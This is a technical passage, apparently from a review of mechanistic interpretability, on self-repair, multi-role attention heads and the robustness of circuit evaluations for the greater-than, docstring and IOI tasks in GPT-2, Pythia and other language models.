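If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a token whose logit is 15 (an invented figure), and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the lost direct effect.

How often the scale shrinks depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, which Rushing and Nanda chose because it shows the effect well, the scale shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They therefore advise against zero ablation.

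In their introduction, Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. But they calculated this figure by dividing the repair from normalisation by the head's direct effect, not by the self-repair, and they limited each value to between 0% and 100% before averaging. They treat the number as a sign that the effect exists rather than a precise measurement.

Normalisation should matter much less in experiments that use a logit difference. Rescaling multiplies the difference between two logits by the same 1.02, which adds only 0.07 to GPT-2 small's average difference of 3.56 on IOI. Consistent with this, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed.

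Individual MLP neurons can also cause self-repair, by the same logic as copy suppression. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron that depends on the head subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for a tenth or more of one head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible change with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

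### Accounting for the damage

Gupta and colleagues bring these sources together in one equation for the IOI task. They ablate the heads that retrieve the right name, the counterparts of the name movers, and measure everything in units of the logit difference:

H = D − R − B − N

- D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose.
- R, the release, is the reduction in suppression by the copy suppression heads.
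- B, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs.
- N is the part due to the final normalisation.
- H, the harm, is the fall in the logit difference at the output.

The equation holds by definition, apart from tiny numerical errors, so it can sort the repair into parts but can't test any explanation of it. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Release supplied 0.32, the backup response 0.51, and normalisation the remaining 0.14. The harm was therefore D − 0.97. If the ten heads had contributed 2 logits, an invented figure, the output would have lost only 1.03.

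Copy suppression heads can release only as much suppression as they applied before the ablation. In GPT-2 XL, they had lowered the logit difference by 0.41, and removing ten retrieval heads released 78% of that. When Gupta and colleagues removed twenty or more, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release.

They then compared six Pythia models, choosing ablations with a deficit of 0.5 logits in each. After suppression was released, about 27% of the deficit remained in the 410-million-parameter model and nearly 90% in the 12-billion-parameter model. This is partly because the small model had more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the large one. After all forms of repair, the logit difference was 0.05 above its original value in the small model and 0.38 below it in the large one.

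A separate test on 2,000 new prompts, with deficits of about 0.8 logits, gives the figures for every size:

| Pythia model | Deficit D | Release R | Backup B | Normalisation N | Harm H | Share of D left after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 27% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 106% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 100% |
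| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 81% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 87% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 91% |

The three smaller models recover completely, and even overshoot, while the three larger ones keep more than half of the damage. The effect of release does not decline steadily with size. In this test it is large at 410M and almost absent at 1B. The remaining damage jumps between 1.4B and 2.8B, where the backup response falls by three quarters.

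In the 1B model, one form of repair also conceals another. The model's backup response is more than a full logit, and Gupta and colleagues traced nearly all of the positive response among its heads to a single head. Yet when they held that head at its original output, the harm rose by only 0.10. When they also held the copy suppression heads, it rose by a further 0.94 and reached about the size of the deficit. The copy suppression heads must therefore have reduced their suppression once the backup head could not respond. They did not do so under a normal ablation, probably because the backup head had already restored the prediction they act on. An R near zero does not mean that a model's copy suppression heads are unable to compensate.

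Each Pythia size is a single trained model, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the variation. Gupta and colleagues also counted exactly two copy suppression heads in every model. If suppression is spread over more heads in the larger models, some of what the table lists as backup is actually release, though the harm would be the same. Release declined similarly in OPT, another family of models, and in Pythia under milder damage. When the researchers rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, 55% of the deficit reached the output in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest.

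### What a small ablation effect can show

If removing a head barely changes the output, the model does not need that head on those prompts, but the head may still supply most of the answer in the intact model. It may also be a backup that does little until another head fails. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head by any score based only on the head's behaviour in the intact model.

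It is less clear how often self-repair misleads a search for circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that the search only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they should stand out even if later components repair much of the damage from removing them. The search is more likely to misjudge heads of borderline importance, or to go wrong on narrow sets of prompts like IOI, where repair can be nearly complete.

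Different experiments answer the different questions:

| Experiment | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Patch only the head's direct path to the logits | What the head itself adds to the answer |
| Ablate the head and let later components react | What the model loses without it, after compensation |
| Ablate the head and hold suspected compensators at their original outputs | How much those components were repairing |
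| Ablate another component before and after removing the head | Whether that component matters more once the head is gone |
| Repeat an ablation with the normalisation scale fixed | How much of the repair is only rescaling |

Gong and colleagues used the comparison in the fourth row to search for backup heads without being told which heads they were. They removed the name movers and ranked every other head by how much the effect of ablating it grew. A documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by ablating them one at a time in the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method detects backups for the particular heads removed rather than a general reaction to damage.

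They then tested whether these heads are responsible for the repair. With the name movers removed, holding the eight documented backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contributions had risen, which suggests that other components made up for part of the loss. Holding the eight heads that their own method ranked highest lowered the logit difference by 0.90, so the documented list probably omits some heads that take part in the repair.

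Holding components fixed also has a weakness, because later layers receive a combination of damaged and undamaged signals that no real prompt would produce. In the 2.8B Pythia model, preventing both the backup heads and the suppressors from reacting raised the harm to 1.77 logits, twice what the ablated heads had contributed. A lack of repair can explain harm only up to the size of that contribution, so some of the rest must come from later components that the intervention disrupted.

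## Heads with several jobs and jobs spread over several heads

L1H4 has two roles in the docstring circuit. At a comma in the function definition it attends to the few most recent tokens, and at the last "param" it acts as an induction head. The label "induction head" therefore describes only part of what it does, and a whole head may be the wrong unit for an explanation.

### The two roles of L1H4

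Heimersheim and Janiak compared the two behaviours on short artificial prompts. Each consisted of the opening marker, a special token, three different words A, B and C, and the same special token again. From the last position, an induction head should attend to A, which followed the special token the first time, while a previous token head should attend to C. The researchers varied the special token:

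| Special token | Where L1H4 attends from the last position |
|---|---|
| "param" | A, as an induction head would |
| A new line and six spaces | A, as an induction head would |
| Comma | The comma itself and a few tokens before it |
| "=" | The same, but with less attention to the current token |
| Most other words, such as "lemon" | Only the opening marker, which probably means that the head is inactive |

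The current token does not fully determine the pattern. When "=" replaced C, L1H4 seemed to act as an induction head even at a comma. Heimersheim and Janiak think this helps with default values, as in `size=None, files="/home"`. At the comma after "None", induction leads back to the argument's name, whereas the previous token is only its default value.

A single head can attend in different ways because its QK circuit can match many kinds of query with many kinds of key, while its OV circuit stays the same. In the docstring example, L1H4 passes on the word "size" in both roles, which is evidence that the head attends in two ways but not that it produces two kinds of output.

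In a follow-up, researchers examined L1H4 on 5,000 prompts sampled from the web text and code used to train the model. They classified about 5 million rows of the head's attention pattern, where each row is the attention from one position. They assigned a row to a known behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the attention. Attention to a few previous tokens was most common, followed by inactivity and by rows that fitted no category. At new lines indented by three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows had no category, but the researchers believe that in most of these the head attended to an earlier line with deeper indentation.

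They then wrote code templates for three of the behaviours and forced L1H4 to attend only to the opening marker at the position where the behaviour should matter:

| Behaviour | Right next token ranked first: intact, then altered | Mean probability of the right token: intact, then altered |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Attending to a deeper indentation | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
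| Attending to previous tokens | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

The same change at other positions had little effect. The drops show that all three behaviours can matter a great deal for predicting the next token, but not how often the model relies on them in ordinary code, because the researchers designed the templates to bring out each behaviour.

### L9H1 and ordered sequences

L9H1 of GPT-2 small, which helps carry the start year in the greater-than task, also helps continue sequences. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied prompts in which, for example, sentences about February and March are followed by "Grant was born in April. Madison was born in". They used the same templates with numerals and number words, and measured the logit of the next item minus that of the last item shown. Removing L9H1 from their circuit lowered this difference by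 35% for numerals, 28% for number words and 43% for months.

From the last position, L9H1 attends strongly to the most recent item in the sequence. To see what it writes, Lan and colleagues took the residual stream after MLP 0 and passed it through the head's OV circuit:

| Token | Three highest outputs of L9H1 |
|---|---|
| "78" | "79", "80", "81" |
| "six" | "seventh", "eighth", "seven" |
| "August" | "ighth", "eighth", "ninth" |

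For the numbers from 1 to 97, the next number was among the top five outputs 87% of the time, compared with 3% for an average head. The number itself was among them 59% of the time.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, independently found heads like this, which they call successor heads, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested heads on eight kinds of ordered token, including numbers, days, months and letters. To qualify, a head must give the next item a higher logit than any other item of its kind for more than half of the tokens tested. The head they studied most closely, L12H0 of Pythia-1.4B, also has a "greater-than bias". Given "third", a head with this bias favours words for later positions, like "sixth", over words for earlier ones, like "first".

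This suggests that in both tasks L9H1 attends to the latest item in an ordered sequence and raises the logits of the items just after it. For a war that began in 1778, "79", "80" and "81" are all valid end years, and "79" is also the next number in a count that has reached "78". In the greater-than study, the heads' outputs had a spike at the start year itself, which seems to conflict with this description, but a shift of one or two years would be hard to see on a grid of about a hundred years. The calculation from the weights also leaves out what layers 1 to 8 add to the head's real input.

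Months fit the description less well. L9H1 turns "August" into ranks such as "ninth" rather than into "September", yet removing it hurts the continuation of months most of all. This would make sense if the head mainly contributed the item's rank and later MLPs turned that into an answer. For most of the sequences, the logit lens shows the right next item only after MLP 9, and removing MLP 9 lowers performance by more than 90%. Later MLPs also do most of the computation in greater-than.

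This broad description covers both tasks, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Lan and colleagues report that the greater-than circuit shares only a few components with their sequence circuits. The other important heads in the sequence circuits are L0H1, L1H5, L4H4 and L7H11, and only L0H1 is also in the greater-than circuit, in its early layers. Neither study tested whether the MLPs use the same part of L9H1's output in both tasks. Researchers could test this by patching only the part that raises the next few numbers and measuring how much greater-than performance falls.

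A successor head can also do jobs unrelated to order, such as completing acronyms. Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages from The Pile and looked at the predictions that L12H0 improved. When they resample-ablated the head's direct effect, succession accounted for 33% of the reduction in loss, copying for 11%, acronyms for 11% and other greater-than predictions for 10%. At least 35% fitted none of these categories. In one acronym case, the head predicted "OSD" while attending to "Defense".

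Attention patterns alone are a poor way to find successor heads. *Successor Heads* describes these as heads that increment the token they attend to, so *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) searched for heads that attend to the current item of a sequence. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the best candidates gave that item at least 78% of their attention. In Pythia 1B, the best candidate gave it only 7% and the previous token 91%, so it may be a previous token head. Yet the three models continued sequences about equally well.

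### Sparse features in attention outputs

If a head mixes several jobs, researchers can look for units smaller than a head. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for every layer of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder but reproduces its own input instead of an MLP's output. The analysis has four steps:

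1. Join the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, before W_O, into one vector z of 768 numbers, 64 from each head.
2. Train the autoencoder so that z ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i + b, where d_i is the direction of feature i and most of the activations f_i are zero.
3. Divide each d_i into 12 slices, one per head, and calculate head k's share of the feature as ‖d_i,k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_i,j‖.
4. For each head, take the ten features in which it has the largest share and read the passages that activate them most.

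All ten features were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, so Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two jobs. They confirmed one case without the autoencoder. L10H2 seemed both to copy digits from earlier in the text and to complete web addresses. On prompts for each task, ablating it raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Induction for "board" and induction for "you" can be separate features, but it is natural to count them as one job. The method can also make a simple head look complicated if the autoencoder learns misleading features, or miss some of a head's jobs if they fall outside its top ten features. Kissane and colleagues therefore regard unrelated features as good evidence of several jobs, but related features as only weak evidence of a single job.

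They label four of the seven heads that carry the start year in the greater-than task (L5H1, L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10) as induction heads. This supports the idea that the heads find the year by induction.

However, L5H1 and L5H5 respond differently to short matches. On random sequences, L5H5 attended to the token that induction would predict with a weight of about 0.7 even when only one preceding token matched. L5H1 gave that token a weight of less than 0.3 in that case, but over 0.7 when the match was longer. A greater-than prompt repeats all of "the year 17", which should be enough for both heads. Kissane and colleagues did not test this prompt, and their table of notable heads does not include L9H1.

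L5H5 and L6H9 also belong to the IOI circuit. The induction heads in that circuit mark the position of the repeated name, but Wang and colleagues could not explain how. The features in layers 5 and 6 suggested that the signal records whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the two layers' outputs at the repeated name with outputs from other prompts. When those prompts had different names and extra filler text, but the same order around "and", 93% of the logit difference was preserved. When they differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", 43% was preserved. So heads that carry a number in one circuit seem to help mark the order of names in another.

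The autoencoders are limited in the areas most relevant to the three 2023 studies. They take the attention pattern as given, so they cannot explain why L1H4 attends differently at a comma and at "param". On IOI sentences, their reconstructions were also too inaccurate to analyse layer 0 or the layers from 7 onwards, which include L9H1 and L10H7. They did yield features related to copy suppression in GPT-2 small.

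### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

Several heads may also share one job. Suppose that when they attend to a certain word, head A writes the vector p + q and head B writes p − q. If both attend to it equally, q cancels and their outputs sum to 2p. Neither head's OV circuit shows this combined effect on its own. A backup head is different because it can do the job without the other head. Researchers use the term "attention superposition" both when several heads share a job in this way and when one head does several jobs.

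He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, designed low-rank sparse attention to separate such jobs. It replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, or units, each of which reads one direction r from the residual stream and writes one direction w:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (r · x_j)

output at position i = the sum of z_i w over the K units with the largest z_i

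Training makes this output match the original layer's as closely as possible. In Pythia-160M, each layer of 12 heads becomes about 6,000 units, with 64 active at each token. Every unit has an attention pattern, so this method can also describe where information comes from. But the units share QK weights in groups of 64, because the output matched less closely when the researchers used smaller QK circuits. Units in a group therefore have the same attention pattern and differ only in what they read and write.

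In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found units for induction, succession and copy suppression. The copy suppression unit attends to an earlier subject and makes the model less likely to repeat it. About a quarter of all units drew on several of the original heads. One unit that predicts "you" by induction corresponds almost equally to L5H0 and L5H7.

He et al. did not study GPT-2 small or the docstring model, so the greater-than heads, or the argument movers L3H0 and L3H6, could still be sharing one job that no single head does alone. Low-rank sparse attention would need improvement before it could recover the docstring circuit, which depends on Q- and K-composition, because He et al. tried and failed to find units that compose in these ways. Most of the units they trained were also inactive.

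### Directions inside a head

*Beyond Components* divides the weights of each head and MLP instead of their outputs. Applied to a QK circuit, singular value decomposition turns the attention score into a sum:

score_ij = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

Each term compares one direction u_k at the destination with one direction v_k at the source, and σ_k sets the term's strength. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms, and each could in principle match something different. The researchers decomposed the OV circuits and both matrices of every MLP in the same way.

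They then learned a mask m_k between 0 and 1 for every term, with as many masks as possible close to 0. For QK circuits, the mask simply scales each term down. For OV circuits and MLPs, activations from a corrupted prompt fill in what the mask removes. Training minimises

KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ Σ_k m_k

where a larger λ removes more terms. The results for GPT-2 small were:

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Exact match |
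|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.86 |

The paper concludes that removing over 95% of the directions has minimal impact on greater-than, but an exact-match score of 0.33 makes this doubtful. Dozens of end years are valid, so the score may be low only because the masked model often chooses a different valid one. The probability difference would have settled this, but the paper does not report it.

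Individual directions seem to have different functions. In L9H1, the strongest direction attends mainly to the first token of the prompt, while several others pick out the start year. In the name mover L9H6, one direction separates names from actions such as "gave", and another responds to names in general. The strongest direction in L9H6 also picks out the first token. Attending to the first token need not be a separate job, since it may be how a head stays inactive, as L1H4 seems to do.

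Singular value decomposition always produces perpendicular directions, whether or not the model's functions are perpendicular. One function might therefore need several directions, or several functions might share one. The researchers acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating each direction as a separate function. The method also analyses each head separately, so it cannot detect a job that exists only in the sum of several heads. Its detailed analysis of greater-than also leaves out the MLPs that make the comparison.

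### Does L10H7 have only one job?

L10H7 is the strongest case for explaining a whole head by one mechanism. Copy suppression explains its roles in both IOI sentences and repeated sequences and, as measured by CSPA, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text. In L12H0 of Pythia-1.4B, succession accounts for only a third of the loss reduction. The measures differ, and squared errors inflate the first figure, but L10H7 still appears to be much closer to having a single job.

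That result does not rule out a smaller second job, particularly one that matters only in rare texts. A finer method might also split L10H7 into many units that each suppress a different group of words. The original explanation would not be wrong in that case, since a single rule for thousands of words is simpler than a list of units. Nobody has proposed a rule for L1H4 that covers induction, recent tokens and indentation. A rule about ordered items looks promising for L9H1, but the evidence for it comes from templates and weights, and nobody has yet given it the kind of test on ordinary text that the rule for L10H7 passed.

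## Later tests of the greater-than and docstring circuits

The researchers who found the greater-than and docstring circuits provided the first evidence for them, using prompts, replacement values and a measure of success they chose themselves. Since 2024, other groups have tested both circuits under different conditions. Both do much better than chance, but their scores and the exact connections they include depend heavily on the method.

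### Comparison with random circuits

A score such as 89% is hard to judge without knowing how well an arbitrary part of the model would do. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) therefore compared published circuits with random ones. They treated a circuit as a set of connections between components and gave every connection outside the circuit its value from a corrupted prompt. For greater-than, the corrupted prompt has the start year "01". They took their set-up from the code for *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, so the connections they tested for greater-than may differ slightly from those Hanna and colleagues tested.

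| Test | Comparison | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Is the circuit closer to the full model than random circuits are? | Yes, even with 90% of the model's connections in each random circuit | Yes, with 30% of the connections in each random circuit |
| Partial necessity | Does removing the circuit do more damage than removing as many random connections from outside it? | Yes | Yes |
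| Partial necessity, stricter version | The same, with random connections from anywhere in the model | Yes | No |
| Minimality | Does every connection matter more than a useless one would? | No | Yes |

To pass the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, a circuit had to beat at least 90% of random circuits. The researchers drew 100 random circuits for each comparison.

The sufficiency result for greater-than shows only that the published circuit contains most of the important connections, not that it is compact. If the behaviour depended on 50 connections, even a random 90% of the model's connections would include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time, and each missing one would carry the false year.

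The docstring circuit's failure on the stricter necessity test is also ambiguous. Shi and colleagues counted any change from the full model's score, up or down, as damage. Two heads in the docstring model, L0H0 and L2H2, interfere with the task, so removing their connections could improve the answers and still count as damage.

For greater-than, replacing every connection in the model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. Replacing every connection is the same as running the model on the "01" prompt, an ordinary sentence, while replacing only some of them mixes signals from two prompts. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used zeros as the replacement values, and they warn against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal causes.

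The minimality test measures the effect of removing a connection e from a circuit C:

δ(e) = average over prompts of |score of C − score of C without e|

For comparison, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, assumed that the path was useless, and measured the effect of removing one of the path's connections. They did this 10,000 times for greater-than and 1,000 times for docstring. A circuit fails the test if the effect of removing at least one of its own connections clearly does not exceed 90% of the effects measured for the random paths.

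The greater-than circuit failed by a wide margin, since about half of its connections could be removed without any loss of faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues had included many connections with weak effects, which may explain some of the excess. The docstring circuit passed, although a few of its connections could also be removed without harm. Useless connections in that small model had effects close to zero, so a connection could pass with even a negligible effect.

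Both circuits failed two stricter tests. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the model to outscore each other on equal numbers of prompts, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points. It ignores the size of the difference in scores, so a circuit that always scored slightly lower than the model would fail. The caption of the results table defines a tick as a rejected hypothesis, but the text makes clear that it means a pass.

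The independence test requires that the model's score with the circuit removed be statistically independent of the full model's score. This is a doubtful test for greater-than, because a model that always behaves as if the year were 1701 scores worse the later the true year is. If the full model also does worse late in the century, the two scores will be related even if the rest of the model has no information about the year.

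### One circuit, several scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies, including the greater-than and docstring studies, and found that no two used the same method.

Tests of these circuits can differ in three ways. They can replace whole heads or single connections, and replacing connections is stricter because it also removes routes that the proposed explanation leaves out. They can use mean or resample ablation. They can also keep the circuit intact at every token position or only at the positions named in the explanation.

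The IOI circuit's published score was 87%, but other reasonable combinations of test settings gave scores below 0% or above 100%. For the docstring circuit, Miller and colleagues found that replacing connections with average values gave much better results than replacing them with values from another prompt. They think Heimersheim and Janiak would have trusted their circuit considerably less if they had used the second method. Limiting the circuit to its stated token positions also changed the scores a great deal, and the low scores suggest that its heads contribute significantly at other positions.

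Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, provide a case with numbers. They kept the same eight docstring heads, replaced the outputs of the other 24 in three ways, and tested each version on 10,000 prompts. The model had to choose among 14 candidate names. They measured faithfulness as

F = (circuit's margin − empty circuit's margin) / (full model's margin − empty circuit's margin)

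where the margin is the average logit of the right name minus that of the strongest wrong one, and the empty circuit has all its heads replaced.

| Replacement for the other 24 heads | Faithfulness | Same answer as the model when it is right | Same answer when it is wrong | Same answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average at each token position | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% | 62.5% |
| Output from a corrupted prompt | 0.765 | 47.2% | 38.9% | 44.3% |
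| One trained constant per head | 0.998 | 81.6% | 42.5% | 67.8% |

The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by the number of prompts that the model answered correctly (6,464) and the number that it did not (3,536). With averages, the circuit has a faithfulness of 102% but gives the same answer as the model on fewer than two thirds of the prompts.

A circuit can also get the lower score under resampling while hardly preferring the right name on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model's average margin for the right name is 0.5 and the empty circuit's is −1.5. A faithfulness of 0.765 then corresponds to an average margin of only 0.03.

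Resampling probably does more harm because it brings in specific wrong names. In an example prompt from Miller and colleagues, one of the wrong candidates is "text", which appears in the corrupted docstring but not in the original. A head outside the circuit can therefore push the output towards one of the wrong candidates. An average over many prompts contains only a little of each name.

The replacement outputs in the original evaluation preserved the docstring's structure, a problem that the trained constants reduce. A constant is the same for every prompt and token position, so it cannot mark the word after "param" or show how far the text has progressed. The eight heads still matched 81.6% of the model's correct answers. This is better evidence that the heads are sufficient, although Zhang and colleagues trained the constants to bring the output as close as possible to the full model's.

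### What automated search recovers

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards through a model and tries removing each connection. ACDC leaves a connection out if removing it raises the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a chosen threshold.

When Zhang and colleagues ran ACDC on the docstring task, it kept 129 connections at one threshold and 52 at a higher one. Under resampling, these circuits had a faithfulness of 0.918 and 0.866, compared with 0.765 for the eight heads, even though keeping eight whole heads leaves far more connections in place. ACDC had recovered much of the behaviour, but which circuit scored best depended on the replacement. With averages instead of resampling, the 129-connection circuit fell to 0.729, while the 52-connection circuit rose to 0.990.

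ACDC's best-known omissions, connections that carry only positional information, also depend on the replacement value. Miller and colleagues returned to two small transformers compiled from known programs. In one, the reference circuit included a connection that carried only token positions. Replacing the connection's value with zeros deletes this information, but resampling, which uses a value from another prompt, preserves it. A search that uses resampling can therefore drop the connection without affecting the output. When the researchers also used resampling to define the reference circuit, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

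Agreement with a hand-made circuit is therefore weak evidence that a search method works. A search could correctly leave out half of the published greater-than connections and have each omission counted as an error. On docstrings, it would also be penalized for including L2H2, which affects the output, and for missing L0H4, which this kind of patching cannot detect.

Most automated searches also give each connection a single score for the whole text. Positive and negative effects at different positions can cancel out, and many small effects can outweigh one large effect. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) scored connections separately at each position for greater-than in GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts for the search and 500 for evaluation. Their circuits achieved similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer connections. This fits the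 original account, in which most of the computation takes place at the start year and the last token.

### Does the docstring circuit make the model's mistakes?

A circuit that explains a model's answers should also reproduce its errors. The docstring model is suited to this test because it got 35% of Zhang and colleagues' prompts wrong. The eight heads predicted the same wrong name as the model in 36% to 43% of these cases, depending on the replacement. A random choice among 14 candidates would match about 7% of the time, so the circuit captures part of what causes the errors but misses most of it.

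The model's errors might be close calls that any small change would reverse. To check this, the researchers paired almost every error with a correct answer that had a similar gap between the model's two leading candidates. With averages as replacements, the circuit matched 72.9% of these correct answers but only 35.8% of the errors. Under resampling, the figures were much closer, at 43.4% and 38.9%, mainly because the circuit matched far fewer of the correct answers.

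A circuit's faithfulness poorly predicted how well it reproduced the model's errors. The comparison below uses averages as replacements and adds a circuit found by EAP-IG, a faster search method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection.

| Docstring circuit | Faithfulness | Model's correct answers matched | Model's errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight heads, found by hand | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
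| ACDC, 52 connections | 0.990 | 74.8% | 37.2% |
| ACDC, 129 connections | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% |
| EAP-IG, 500 connections | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

The less faithful the circuit, the more of the model's errors it reproduced. The formula for F helps explain this, because F increases with the average margin for the *right* name. A circuit that corrects some of the model's mistakes gains margin on those prompts, which can offset losses elsewhere.

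Some of the missing errors could come from L0H0 and L2H2, the two interfering heads, which the hand-made circuit leaves out. Others might come from line counting, which the circuit was never meant to explain. Adding L0H0 and L2H2 back to the circuit and recounting the matching errors would test the first possibility.

Zhang and colleagues did a similar experiment, but only for IOI. The published circuit reproduced 14.2% of GPT-2 small's errors on 26,000 new prompts. Restoring heads at particular positions, chosen by 63 rules, raised this to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reached at most 41.3%. Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence, which has no role in the published IOI explanation. When the added heads received information about "snack" instead of the original object, such as "bone",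 the circuit gave the right name in 107 of 137 cases.

This test could not be run on greater-than because GPT-2 small's most likely answer is always correct on the original prompts. On the reversed prompts, which give a war's end year first, the circuit recovers most of the model's mistaken preference for later years. That preference is an average, so it does not show whether the circuit and the model choose the same year.

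### How much discovered greater-than circuits vary

If the same search gives different circuits for slightly different data, a single result is unreliable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, produced 330 greater-than circuits for GPT-2 small by varying the data, the replacement values and several settings of the search. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only four appeared in more than 80%. (The text says seven, but the accompanying table lists four.) Some of the most relevant were:

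| Connection | Share of the 330 circuits |
|---|---|
| MLP 10 to the logits | 91.5% |
| MLP 9 to MLP 10 | 89.1% |
| L9H9 to the logits | 83.9% |
| MLP 8 to the logits | 64.8% |
| MLP 11 to the logits | 62.4% |
| L8H8 to MLP 10 | 51.8% |
| L9H1 to the logits | 51.8% |

The late MLPs are fairly consistent, which supports the original account, but the heads are not. Of the original seven heads, only L9H1 and L8H8 appear in the 50 most common connections. L9H9, a name mover in IOI, appears far more often, although the published greater-than circuit does not include it. Hanna and colleagues changed only the last two digits of the start year, whereas other replacements can also reveal components that respond to the century or the wording. The table therefore reflects both uncertainty about one task and differences between tasks.

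To measure variation more directly, Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the same data. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For greater-than, they report averages of 0.42 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.33 in its instruction-tuned version. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.42 share about 59% of their connections. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

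Changing the method can have an even larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that had three connections in common, an index of 0.086. Yet the circuits were almost equally faithful, as each gave a different answer from the full model on only about 20% of prompts.

Some of this variation comes from the model itself. When the researchers calculated exact effects in GPT-2 small, the effect of a typical connection varied between prompts by about half its average size. The gradient-based approximation made the variation much larger, often larger than the average effect.

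Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, improved EAP-IG's approximation with a method called CEAP. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps. At each step, it measures the gradient, which is how strongly the output would respond to a small change in an activation. It then multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change. CEAP instead multiplies each gradient by the activation's change in that step and adds up the results.

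Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 while the gradient is 0, and then by 0.1 while the gradient is 10. Its real contribution to the output is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 1 by the average gradient of 5, which gives 5. CEAP multiplies each rise by the gradient at that step and adds the results, which gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.

Wu and colleagues searched for circuits for greater-than and two other tasks in GPT-2 small and three other models. They ran each search on four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from a set of about 10,000. CEAP's circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Part of the earlier instability therefore came from the search method.

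They also explain some of the extreme scores for individual prompts. Miller and colleagues had found IOI prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's performance. Such scores usually arise when the full model hardly prefers either answer, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. Even so, the circuit's output may be close to the model's.

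Different but defensible analyses can lead to different broad conclusions as well as different individual connections. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared pairs of circuits from such analyses. Even with circuit size held fixed, the most important band of layers differed in 27% of the pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same size.

### Transfer between prompt variants

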